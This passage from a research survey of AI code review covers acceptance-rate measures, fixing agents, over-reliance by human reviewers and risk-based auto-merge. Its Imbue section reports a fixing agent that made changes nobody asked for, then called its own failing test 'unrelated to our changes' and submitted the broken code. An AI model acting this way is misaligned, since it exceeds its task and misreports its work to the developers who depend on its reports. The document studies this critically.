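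Reviewer B comments that level 2 gets no discount, and the author fixes it. B's only other comment is a false alarm, which the author rejects. B's acceptance rate is 50%, although B found the expensive bug and A didn't. A's miss doesn't affect its own acceptance rate, because the rate counts only posted comments.

A company that tuned its reviewer to raise the acceptance rate could easily end up with more comments about naming. Acceptance rate is more useful for identifying a noisy tool. If a team rejects nearly all of a tool's comments, the tool is probably wasting the team's time.

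### Responses on GitHub

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers left in 341 popular Python projects. The study counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked its thread as resolved. By this measure, developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

The three products comment on different things, which may explain part of the gap. About 88% of Cursor's and Codex's resolved comments concerned functional defects, where the program does something wrong or lacks something it needs, compared with only 18% of Copilot's. Copilot commented at least as often on documentation and on other ways to write the same code.

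Authors accept comments about matters such as documentation, naming and structure somewhat more readily than comments about how the program behaves. Cynthia and colleagues also used a broader measure, which counted a comment as useful if a person resolved the thread or replied that they had fixed the problem. Their counts work out to 74% for the first kind of comment and 67% for comments about behavior. The highest rate, 84%, was for 653 comments that gave no explanation. Most of these were about documentation, formatting or names, where the suggested edit needs little explaining.

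Convenience also seems to matter. Of the comments that included an edit the author could apply directly on GitHub, 75.5% were useful by this measure, compared with 64.6% of the others. A ready-made edit may show that the reviewer understood the problem, but it also makes wrong advice easier to accept. Even a statistical model that combined this feature with the others predicted which comments developers would act on only slightly better than chance.

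Cynthia and colleagues classed the most active fifth of each project's developers as core developers. Of the comments that authors resolved on their own pull requests, core developers resolved 78% of Copilot's, 55% of Cursor's and 58% of Codex's. They accounted for a smaller share of functional-defect fixes than of other fixes. Core developers also open more pull requests, so they presumably receive more comments. Without knowing how many comments each group received, we can't tell whether experienced developers are more likely to accept them.

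### Why comments stay unresolved

Authors rarely explain why they leave a comment unresolved. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, only 655 had a reply from the pull request's author. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of these discussions:

| Developer's response | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the advice but left the thread open | 114 |
| The code is like this on purpose | 112 |
| The suggestion is wrong | 67 |
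| Disagreed with or questioned the comment | 39 |
| Needs more discussion | 36 |
| Passed the work to an agent or a colleague | 31 |
| Put it off until later | 25 |
| An acceptable trade-off | 19 |
| The code already handles this | 12 |
| Not worth doing | 11 |
| Unclear | 4 |

About a quarter of these "unresolved" comments had therefore succeeded. The opposite error also happens, because anyone on the project can close a thread without changing the code.

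Core developers defended the code as intentional in 29% of their discussions, compared with 17% for other developers. They may know more about why the code was written that way. In one case, the AI reviewer suggested a different way of logging, and the developer explained that the logs were meant to go to Docker, the software running the program. A reviewer would be unlikely to know this unless someone had written it down.

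AI reviewers look much worse when judged only on comments that received replies. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit posted between September 2023 and September 2025, and analysed the 31,073 that had received a reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of these, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%.

An author who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying, so replies probably overstate how often developers disagree. The acceptance rate for all 332,693 comments would be about 3% if everyone who didn't reply ignored the comment, and about 94% if they all made the change. Developers rejected 36% of the comments about the program's behaviour as invalid, which covers false alarms, repeated points and suggestions outside the scope of the change. For comments about maintainability, the most common reason for rejection was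 a conflict with the project's own coding practices.

### OpenAI, Google and Atlassian

Companies can also check whether the code later changed, which avoids relying on replies or closed threads. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors at OpenAI changed the code after 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments, often with help from Codex. The rate was lower on code that Codex had written itself. Google also used later edits to evaluate AutoCommenter, which checks code against the company's written best practices, because developers gave explicit feedback on only about 10% of its comments in the review tool. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that developers resolved an estimated 40% or so of the comments.

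Atlassian, which makes Jira, ran one of the larger deployments. Its RovoDev reviewer reads each change first and posts suggestions that a person can accept with one click. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) covers a year of use in more than 1,900 repositories and reports that 38.7% of the comments led to a code change in a later commit. Engineers praised the reviewer's error detection but said it could give wrong or unusable advice when it lacked context.

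Atlassian also reports that the median time to finish a pull request fell by 30.8% and that people wrote 35.6% fewer review comments. Fewer human comments could mean that RovoDev had already raised the same points, or that people were reading less carefully. Atlassian, which sells RovoDev, has a reason to prefer the first explanation.

Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* reports that developers resolved between 36% and 43% of comments on readability, bugs and maintainability, but fewer of those on design, which often require broader changes or more discussion. Atlassian recommends focusing on the types that developers resolve. This would cut noise, but it could also remove some of the most valuable comments. For example, a design comment would count as unresolved in this month's acceptance rate even if it persuaded a team to restructure its payment code next month.

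### An early study at Beko

The home-appliance company Beko started using an AI reviewer in November 2023. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied 4,335 pull requests from three of its software projects, including 1,568 opened after the reviewer was introduced. The data end in September 2024. The reviewer used a GPT-4 model, so these early results describe a much weaker system than current ones.

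Authors had to label every comment before they could close a pull request. Of 1,408 AI comments, they labelled 73.8% "Resolved", meaning they had made the suggested change, and 21.3% "Won't fix", meaning the comment was wrong or impossible to act on. The resolved share ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another.

The number of later edits suggests that developers marked too many comments "Resolved". About 1,040 comments had that label, but Cihan and colleagues counted only 157 commits (saved sets of edits) after review comments. For all the labels to be accurate, each commit would have had to address more than six AI comments on average, although the reviewer left fewer than four per pull request. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have chosen "Resolved" without making the change. This was probably the easiest way to close the pull request.

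Meanwhile, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The three projects differed a lot:

| Project | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Online sales portal | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min |
| Management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min |
| AI tools | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min |

Cihan and colleagues suggest that pull request authors needed the extra time to answer the AI's comments. This is plausible, since people had previously written only 0.31 comments per pull request. But the study had no comparison group, and much of the data comes from the summer, when more developers were on holiday. The AI tools project adopted the reviewer only in April 2024, so most of its data from after adoption comes from those months. Human comments fell only slightly, to 0.28 per pull request, so there is little sign that the AI was replacing human review.

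Developers still mostly liked the tool. Of the 22 who answered a survey, 14 thought it had slightly improved code quality. Their complaints included false alarms and suggestions unrelated to the task. One said that every fix triggered a new review and that the new comments were often redundant.

These definitions of acceptance differ enough that the rates shouldn't be used to rank the tools:

| AI reviewer | A comment counts as accepted if | Rate |
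|---|---|---|
| Beko's reviewer | The author labels it "Resolved" | 73.8% |
| Copilot, on GitHub | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor, on GitHub | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex, on GitHub | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 54.8% |
| Codex, at OpenAI | The author changes the code | 52.7% |
| AutoCommenter, at Google | Later edits appear to resolve it | About 40% |
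| RovoDev, at Atlassian | A later commit changes the code | 38.7% |
| CodeRabbit, on GitHub | The developer accepts it, among comments with a reply | 36.4% |

The three highest rates all rely on someone clicking a label or closing a thread. Measures based on edits give lower rates, but the tools and teams also differ, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

### Agents that answer the comments

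A fixing agent can save authors some of the work that Beko's developers complained about. In 2025, Meta tried a cautious version in which a model wrote patches in response to human reviewers' comments. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), authors accepted 21.2% of the patches they saw when the system ran on GPT-4o. Showing the patches to reviewers slowed reviews, so Meta collapsed them in the reviewers' view and left authors to deal with them.

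Anthropic's Claude Ship, released in November 2026, combines Code Review with Claude Approvals and a fixing agent called PR Steward, which responds to review comments, failed CI checks and merge conflicts (edits that clash with someone else's). Pogorelec reports that PR Steward can't approve or merge a pull request. After each round of edits, it posts a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it, and a developer can tell it to stop.

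Developers can start a similar loop themselves with the /ship command, which Osmani (2026) describes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*. Suppose the shop's developer runs it on the faulty discount change. Claude commits the pending edits, opens a pull request and reviews it. If the review reports that level 2 gets no discount, Claude decides whether the finding is valid and, if so, fixes the condition. It then watches the pull request for up to seven days and works on any new comments or failed checks.

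By default, /ship reads comments only from the developer, people with permission to change the repository, and Claude's own GitHub app. If the developer adds another bot, Claude treats that bot's comments as claims to check against the code. Claude won't commit pending edits to files that set its own rules, such as REVIEW.md, or to files whose names suggest they contain passwords. Because each fix can prompt new comments, a team may want to cap the number of rounds.

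The biggest change is who decides whether a comment is right. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. With /ship, Claude judges the comments first, and the developer may see only the finished edit.

Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team's merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. Automated review was only part of the team's process, so we can't attribute the improvement to the fixing agent. The number of reverts may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, there would be 20% more reverts.

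Acceptance rate means much less once an agent makes the edits. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) studied 65 days of use of Kleene, an AI reviewer they built at the Japanese company GA technologies. In 273 of 942 sessions, Kleene ran in an automatic mode, where it repairs the code and records the result without asking the developer. A comment marked "fixed" may therefore show only that Kleene acted on its own advice.

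One edit can also count several times. In one part of the study, 190 comments had a recorded code change, and 58 of them were on the same line as another of the 190. If three agents report the missing level-2 discount and the author fixes it once, the records could show three accepted comments.

### A changed line may still contain the bug

A fixing agent also has to decide when it has dealt with a comment. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, illustrates the difficulty with a function that reads a quantity typed by a user. The function should reject zero and negative numbers, but a reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The code then goes through four revisions:

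1. The author reformats the line. The review tool marks the comment as outdated, but the function still accepts −3.
2. The author adds a check that rejects negative numbers. The reviewer's example now works, but the function still accepts zero.
3. The author moves the check into a separate helper function and corrects it. The bug is gone.
4. Someone edits the helper function, and the original function accepts zero again.

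A tool that looks for changed lines would count the comment as resolved after the first revision. A test of the reviewer's example would pass after the second revision. A tool that marked the comment resolved after the third revision would be wrong after the fourth, unless it checked again. A later edit could easily undo a fix in a long loop, where an agent answering the tenth comment edits code that it changed in response to the third comment.

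Alenezi proposes keeping a test for each comment and rerunning it whenever code that the test depends on changes. On artificial revision histories covering 441 problems, this method detected 80% of the bugs that came back, while a method that stopped after its first passing test detected none. The histories came from small Python programs, so they don't show how often bugs return in real projects. The tests also have to cover the whole problem, because rerunning a test that only tries −3 wouldn't reveal that a function wrongly accepts zero.

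### How a request for tests broke a correct fix

Fixing agents can also damage code that was correct before the review. In April 2026, the AI company Imbue published an experiment in which one agent wrote a solution to a programming task, a second reviewed it, and a third edited the code in response. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems with tests that the fixing agent couldn't see.

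Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* opens with a bug in the web browser qutebrowser, which scaled a colour's hue incorrectly when users set it as a percentage. Claude Opus corrected the calculation, and its code passed every test.

The AI reviewer then reasonably asked for tests covering percentages and boundary values, since Opus hadn't added any tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model acting as the fixer, wrote them but also changed how the code rounded numbers, which nobody had asked for. When it ran the tests, one for the colour white failed. The new rounding had caused the failure, but Sonnet concluded that it was "unrelated to our changes" and submitted the code.

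An acceptance count would record this as a success because the reviewer asked for tests and the fixer added them. The CI checks should catch the broken colour if they include the failing test and nobody dismisses the failure the way Sonnet did.

Imbue calls this kind of unrequested edit "overreach". It doesn't seem to have been common enough to lower scores overall. In the main experiment, review and fixing produced no statistically significant change in the average test score, and in more than 70% of trials the score didn't change at all. On one task about firewall settings, the reviewer found a real mistake, and all four combinations of fixer and comment format raised the result from 22 of 23 tests passing to all 23.

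An average near zero can hide both improvements and damage. It can also leave out useful edits the tests don't measure, such as one that stopped qutebrowser from repeating setup work every time it looked up its version.

To examine the damage more closely, Imbue took 15 tasks where the original code already passed every test. The reviewer reported something on eight of them, and six of those reports asked for more tests. After the fixers responded, the code for one of the 15 tasks was worse. With one failure among the eight solutions that received reports, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about half.

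### Shorter comments and softer instructions

Imbue also varied the fixer and the length of the comments. The full comments included the reviewer's reasoning and were more than 6,000 characters long, while the summaries were under 1,000. The table shows how many lines the fixers changed in 64 trials on 16 tasks.

| Fixer | Comments | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
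| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

Comment length made little difference to how many lines Opus changed, but Sonnet changed more than twice as many when it saw the full comments. One large edit can shift these averages a lot. If each row covers 16 trials, as the totals suggest, the 343-line edit accounts for about 21 of Sonnet's 46 lines. Without the largest edit in each of Sonnet's rows, the averages would be about 26 and 10, so those two edits don't explain the whole difference.

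In one case the larger edit was clearly worse, though that isn't always true. Opus had changed how the automation tool Ansible works with a Linux security system, and its code passed 16 of 17 tests. The reviewer reported a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. Given the summary, Sonnet fixed all three by changing four lines, and the score stayed at 16. Given the full comments, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the score fell to 8. According to Imbue, the extra analysis gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own approach, which was wrong.

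A person deciding whether a finding is right benefits from the reviewer's reasoning, but a weaker fixing agent may do better without it. A team could keep the explanation for people and send the agent only the summary, though Imbue's evidence for this comes from a small number of tasks in two projects.

Softening one sentence in the fixer's instructions also helped. The original prompt told the agent to fix the issues identified in the review. Imbue tried alternatives, such as telling it to address an issue only when confident that the fix was correct. Every alternative reduced Sonnet's unrequested edits and eliminated its worst failures, and the exact wording didn't seem to matter. Opus, which had already made smaller edits under the original prompt, behaved much the same with the softer ones.

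The softer instruction lets an agent skip a difficult finding even when the finding is correct, and Imbue doesn't report how often this happened. Imbue recommends that people concentrate on the findings the agent skips, which only works if the agent leaves those comments unresolved.

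## How an AI first pass affects human reviewers

Most teams still have a person read a change after the AI reviewer has commented on it. A person who reads the whole change can find bugs that the AI missed, but one who only checks the AI's findings won't, so the team gets the benefit of only one review.

### Relying on the AI too much or too little

Over-reliance means relying on a tool more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose the AI reviewer's only comment on the online shop's discount change is to suggest a clearer variable name. A colleague would normally compare the new condition with the pricing rule, but assumes the AI has done so and approves the change. As a result, customers at level 2 lose their discount.

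Under-reliance is the opposite mistake. For example, the AI reviewer might correctly report that level 2 gets no discount, but the colleague dismisses the comment without checking it because the AI has raised a dozen false alarms that week. One developer told Newman and colleagues that the first versions of their company's review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore it.

Calibrated trust means relying on the tool as much as its accuracy on a given change warrants. AI catches bugs more reliably in some changes than in others, so the right amount of trust varies. Suppose one change in ten contains a serious bug, and the AI never comments on a sound change. If it catches 80% of the bugs in small, self-contained changes, a review with no findings lowers the chance of a bug from 10% to about 2%. If it catches only 40% of the bugs in changes that affect distant code, the chance is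 still about 6%. A reviewer with little time should spend most of it on changes that affect distant code.

### How a list of findings steers a reader

A list of findings gives a reviewer an obvious way to work. They open the first marked line, read the code around it, decide whether the comment is right, and go on to the next. After eight comments, they may have used most of their time and feel they have covered the change, although they have read only the code near the comments.

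Checking an AI's review comment is a narrower task than reading the code. The reviewer decides whether the comment is correct, and may never consider what could go wrong on lines the AI didn't comment on.

When an AI reviewer lists no problems, human reviewers have no findings to check and can easily take the empty list to mean the code is cleared. OpenAI had already begun to see this with its own reviewer.

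### The experiment by Tufano and colleagues

The best evidence on how an AI first pass affects human reviewers comes from a controlled experiment with 29 developers, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024). Twenty-eight were working professionals, and the other had been one before starting a graduate degree. They averaged 11.4 years of programming experience, though three had never taken part in code review.

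The developers reviewed six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game. Each program had a Java version and a Python version, and the versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers planted 48 issues across the twelve versions. They classified about 14 as functional bugs, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. The rest were problems such as duplicated code, overlong methods, and documentation that didn't match the program.

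Each developer was assigned three programs, one for each of these conditions:

- They reviewed the program without AI.
- They started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or add to.
- They started from a complete list of the planted issues. The researchers had written it and had GPT-4 reword it, but they told the developers that it was automatically generated. This simulated a future AI reviewer that finds everything important.

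The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

| | No AI | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the list they were given (average) | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues they kept from it (average) | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in their final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
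| Total time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence in the review, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

When developers started from GPT-4's review, they reported about four more issues per program, mostly minor ones, but found no more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated how serious the issues were, from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found without AI averaged 1.8, and the other issues that GPT-4 reported averaged 1.6.

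GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers kept most of what GPT-4 reported. If they had also reviewed the code as effectively as the developers without AI, their final reviews would have contained around 70% of the planted issues. Their reviews contained 50%, so they added very little to GPT-4's list.

Developers commented on about as many lines per review with AI as without it, but those who started from the same AI review tended to comment on the same lines. The total number of different lines fell from 484 to 371, when it should have risen if developers had read as usual and added GPT-4's comments to their own. This matters most for teams that ask two people to review each change, because the second person adds less if both start from the same AI review. The researchers didn't record eye movements, so they know where developers reported problems but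 not what else they read.

The AI reviews didn't save time either. The extra 14 minutes could be due to chance, because review times varied a lot, but even the developers with a complete and correct list were no faster than those without one. They still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Neither kind of list significantly changed how confident developers were in their reviews.

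GPT-4's review of the Python stopwatch program reported no issues, although the program had four planted ones. The analysis pools this review with the others, so we can't tell whether the developers took the lack of reported issues to mean the code was fine.

Developers had almost exactly the same odds of finding a planted issue with GPT-4's review as without it, but the experiment was small and the margin of error is wide. If people find 50% of such issues alone, the data are compatible with anything from about 33% to 66% with GPT-4's help. The planted issues were more serious than the others on average, but most of them weren't bugs, so the experiment gives only weak evidence about severe bugs. The developers were also reading whole programs they had never seen before, whereas most reviewers read changes to code they know.

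Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which 85 people reviewed code with or without existing comments. The comments helped reviewers find particular types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked.

### Would a better AI reviewer change the result?

GPT-4 is now a very old model, and in this experiment it had a one-sentence prompt and couldn't run the code. Current AI reviewers are clearly much better, although the best agent's 71.9% recall on CRBugBench isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 42%.

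Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a 2026 model. Yang and colleagues still relied on the original experiment in October 2026 when they warned against trusting AI reviews too much. Other recent experiments on human reviewers also used older models. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), for example, people chose between patches by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

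Developers who started their reviews from a complete list of issues kept nearly everything on it, so their final reviews included about as many of the planted issues as the list did. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from OpenAI. Models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than human contractors who were paid to review it. Contractors working with one of these models caught about as many bugs as the model alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

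In both studies, a person with an AI review did about as well as the better of the two alone, but worse than we'd expect from two independent reviewers. If this still holds, teams will catch more bugs as AI reviewers get stronger, and human reviewers will mainly contribute by removing false alarms. Teams will miss most of the bugs that the AI misses, including some that people would have caught on their own.

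### What developers at one large company report

Newman and colleagues, three of whom work at Microsoft, asked developers there how AI has changed code review. They interviewed 24 people, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. About 9% of the people they emailed responded.

Among developers surveyed, 78% said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said they were faster and 11% said they were slower. These are self-reported opinions, and quality is especially hard for reviewers to judge because they don't see the bugs they missed. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment could easily have thought that GPT-4 improved their reviews, because their lists of issues got longer.

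At the same time, 56% said keeping up with the number of pull requests had become harder since AI began helping people write code, and 22% said it had become easier. The researchers compared this difficulty with four measures of AI review, such as whether people used it themselves and how often they saw AI comments, and found that none was associated with less difficulty. People who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up, but the correlation was only 0.16, so AI use accounts for less than 3% of the variation in difficulty.

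AI review could help a lot and still produce this result. Suppose developers on a busy team rate their difficulty at 8 out of 10, and their rating falls to 6 after they adopt an AI reviewer. Developers on a quiet team rate theirs at 3 and don't use AI. A later survey would find a rating of 6 among AI users and 3 among the others, so the tool would appear to increase difficulty.

Something like this probably happened at the company. One interviewee said he wrote his review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews. But the data would look much the same if AI review had no effect. The comparison is also less clear because only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing. A company could test whether AI review helps people keep up by turning it on for randomly chosen teams and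 comparing them with the rest.

When asked about using AI for code review, 46% of developers said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on it. Newman and colleagues found strategies that helped with other problems, such as wrong or long-winded comments, but none that helped with over-reliance.

### The strategies that developers found most useful

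The researchers also asked which changes to the review process had helped, apart from AI review tools. Respondents marked the strategies they had used or seen, then picked the two most helpful. The table shows the five they picked most often, along with training, which few had tried.

| Strategy | Used or seen | In their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
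| Authors explain what the change is for and why they made it that way | 36% | 26% |
| Someone writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward code review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors ask for review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team holds training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |

This ranking favours strategies that many people have tried. Only 12% had tried training sessions, but most of them ranked the sessions in their top two, so training may be more useful than its low position suggests.

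Developers' highest-rated strategy for using AI was having the code's author or an AI review the code before anyone else does. They also rated multiple passes or multiple agents highly, although merging several reviews was a poor use of money on CRBugBench. The ratings measure how helpful developers found each strategy, which doesn't always match how many bugs it catches.

Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through rounds of AI review before they ask for a human one. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code themselves before looking at the AI's findings. A team can do both. The author of the discount change could run the AI reviewer and fix what it finds. A colleague could then read the revised change without seeing any AI comments, write down their own, and only then open the AI's remaining findings. This would keep the AI's findings from influencing the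 colleague's first reading, but the colleague might still assume that code an AI has already checked must be fine. It would save the colleague time only where the author had already fixed problems that the colleague would otherwise have had to write up.

### Do explanations help people judge the AI?

Explanations might make it easier for human reviewers to tell an AI reviewer's good findings from its bad ones. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people nine small pull requests, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o to accept or reject it. Some recommendations came with no reasons, some with a list of review comments, and some with both comments and detailed explanations attached to particular pieces of code.

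| What people saw | Trust in the AI, out of 5 | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89% |
| Recommendation, comments and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77% |

People said they trusted the AI most when it gave detailed explanations, but they agreed with it most when it gave only comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give people more to disagree with. Every participant who expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning had seen the detailed version, and one rejected the AI's recommendation after noticing that the explanation didn't support it. But the two versions with reasons didn't differ significantly in either trust or agreement, so the suggestion is more of a hypothesis than a finding. Because of a programming mistake, some pull requests also appeared with some types of explanation more often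 than others.

The study measured trust and agreement, and it can't show whether explanations lead to better decisions. Every AI recommendation matched the project maintainers' decision, so a participant who followed the AI without reading anything would have been "right" all nine times. A useful follow-up would include some wrong recommendations and count how often people reject them.

Even a higher trust score isn't clearly good. One questionnaire item asked whether people could count on the system "to be correct all the time". Anyone who strongly agrees with this about an AI reviewer is over-relying on it.

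### Tools that point people to risky code

Other researchers have designed tools to help reviewers decide which code to read closely. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with 17 practitioners to develop one for large AI-written changes. The reviewer starts with an overview of the change, then looks at the files one at a time, and finally reads small groups of related edits. The tool marks files and lines as riskier if people have rarely changed them. An AI "judge" also rates parts of the change red, yellow or green.

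The researchers showed practitioners a video of a prototype and asked for their opinions. They received 97 responses but discarded 54 that appeared to be AI-generated. Of the remaining 43 people, 63% thought the tool would help them make better decisions about merging, and 52% thought they would need less effort to judge whether code was trustworthy. About a third had taken part in the earlier workshops, so they may have been inclined to like the tool. Nobody used it to review code, so the study measured people's expectations, not whether they would trust the tool in use or make correct decisions with it.

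Meta has built a system called ARCTIC with similar aims. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes how it looks for "drift", where a coding agent does something other than what the developer asked for. One model infers the developer's intent from their conversation with the agent and any linked documents, without seeing the code. Another describes what the code does, without seeing the author's summary. The system then compares the two descriptions. For the discount change, the intent might be "10% off for levels 2 to 4" and the description "10% off for levels 3 and 4". The mismatch at level 2 would show a reviewer where to look.

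Another part, Spotlight, picks out the few pieces of a diff that most need human attention. On a benchmark of 298 diffs, it did 2.4 times as well as Meta's existing AI reviewer at judging whether a diff needed a comment. The benchmark did not test whether Spotlight helps people make better decisions. It also left out problems that a reviewer couldn't identify from the diff alone, and AI reviewers are worst at bugs that depend on other code. If Spotlight shares this weakness, it could draw people towards the bugs that AI finds easily and away from those where they are most needed.

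Maddila and colleagues also report that since launch, nobody has traced a defect to a diff that its author reviewed with the system. This is encouraging, but the company is reporting on its own tool, and the result depends on how many such diffs there were and how thoroughly people looked for the causes of later defects.

Both tools could steer reviewers the way a list of findings does. Marking code as safe suggests even more clearly than leaving no comment that reviewers can skip it. To test for this, researchers would need to plant bugs in code the tool marks as safe.

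### What reviewers say and do about AI-written code

Reviewers say they are more careful with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them.

Reviewers also wanted different evidence for AI-written code than for human-written code. For human-written code, the most common reason to feel sure enough to approve was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41%). For AI-written code, 24% chose this, and 55% said they needed to reason through the critical cases themselves. If they ran out of time to check something that was probably fine, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

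These answers describe what people think they do, and the survey didn't measure whether their decisions were correct. The experiments are less encouraging. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), software engineers spent longer looking at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues that did measure correct decisions, in which 385 developers chose whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written made no clear difference to what they accepted, but they accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex.

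This suggests that keeping changes simple enough to check will help more than telling reviewers to be careful with AI-written code. It may also help more than warning them not to trust an AI reviewer too much.

### More time for design, or less careful reading?

Supporters of AI review argue that it handles small mistakes and leaves people free to consider whether a change is well designed and solves the right problem. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards these questions, and 14% disagreed. Of the developers asked how they used AI for review, 79% said they used it to understand a change or guide their review.

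Some developers have moved to higher-level questions because there is too much code to read line by line. Since AI began helping people write code, 47% said they were more often unable to review as thoroughly as they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. More than half said they had less patience and focus for review, and 62% said their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring. One developer described himself as "just a pass through back to these LLMs" because code authors handed his comments to their coding agents.

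Activity on GitHub also suggests that people are reading code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at more than 2,000 open-source repositories run by AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Since early 2024, people have continued to review about 80% of the pull requests that show no sign of AI involvement, but they write fewer comments per thousand lines. The number of comments is only a rough guide to attention, because an AI reviewer may have made the same points first, or the additional code may need less discussion.

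None of this shows that AI reviewers are to blame, since the volume of AI-written code would have strained people's attention anyway. Tufano and colleagues' experiment is more informative because everyone had the same amount of code to read. If a good AI review frees people to look for other problems, the developers with the complete list should have found more of them. They reported about 5.6 issues beyond those on the list. The developers without AI reported 7.7 issues, about two of them planted, which leaves about 5.7 others. The list therefore made almost no difference to how many other issues people found. However, the programs were small and raised few design questions, and the developers had no queue of other changes waiting.

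There is better evidence that AI findings steer how people read code than that they free people to do better work on design. Nobody seems to have measured the second effect. The steering probably does little harm on simple changes, where current AI reviewers miss less. It is a bigger risk on large or unfamiliar changes, so it seems sensible for people to read the code in those changes before they see the findings.

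A company with enough reviewers could test this itself by planting bugs in practice changes, showing the AI's findings to half of the reviewers at the start and to the other half only after they had written their own comments, and counting how many bugs each group found. Each group would need nearly 400 chances to find a bug for the test to reliably distinguish a 50% detection rate from a 60% one, whereas Tufano and colleagues had about 96.

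## Letting low-risk changes merge without human review

Reviewers would have more time for difficult changes if the safest ones could merge without them. Meta (2022) ruled this out in an engineering post: "every diff must be reviewed, without exception." By May 2026, to keep up with the growing volume of code, the company was letting some diffs land without human review through RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams and colleagues describe. RADAR sorts diffs by who or what wrote them, applies a set of eligibility rules and a risk score, and has an AI reviewer read the code. A diff that fails any step on its route goes to a person.

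Like Meta, the web-hosting company Vercel does this. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes an AI agent at Vercel that reviews and merges most of the pull requests in one large repository.

### The risk score

The Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a diff is to cause a production incident. Meta built it for code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when the company used to stop engineers from landing changes. At first, experts listed the riskiest folders, and Meta held up changes to those. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) compared these lists with a statistical model on past diffs. The lists would have held up 27.3% of all diffs and 38% of those that caused incidents. The model would have caught 60.8% of the diffs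 that caused incidents while holding up the same number of diffs overall. It used data such as whether a file had been involved in an earlier incident and how many lines had changed.

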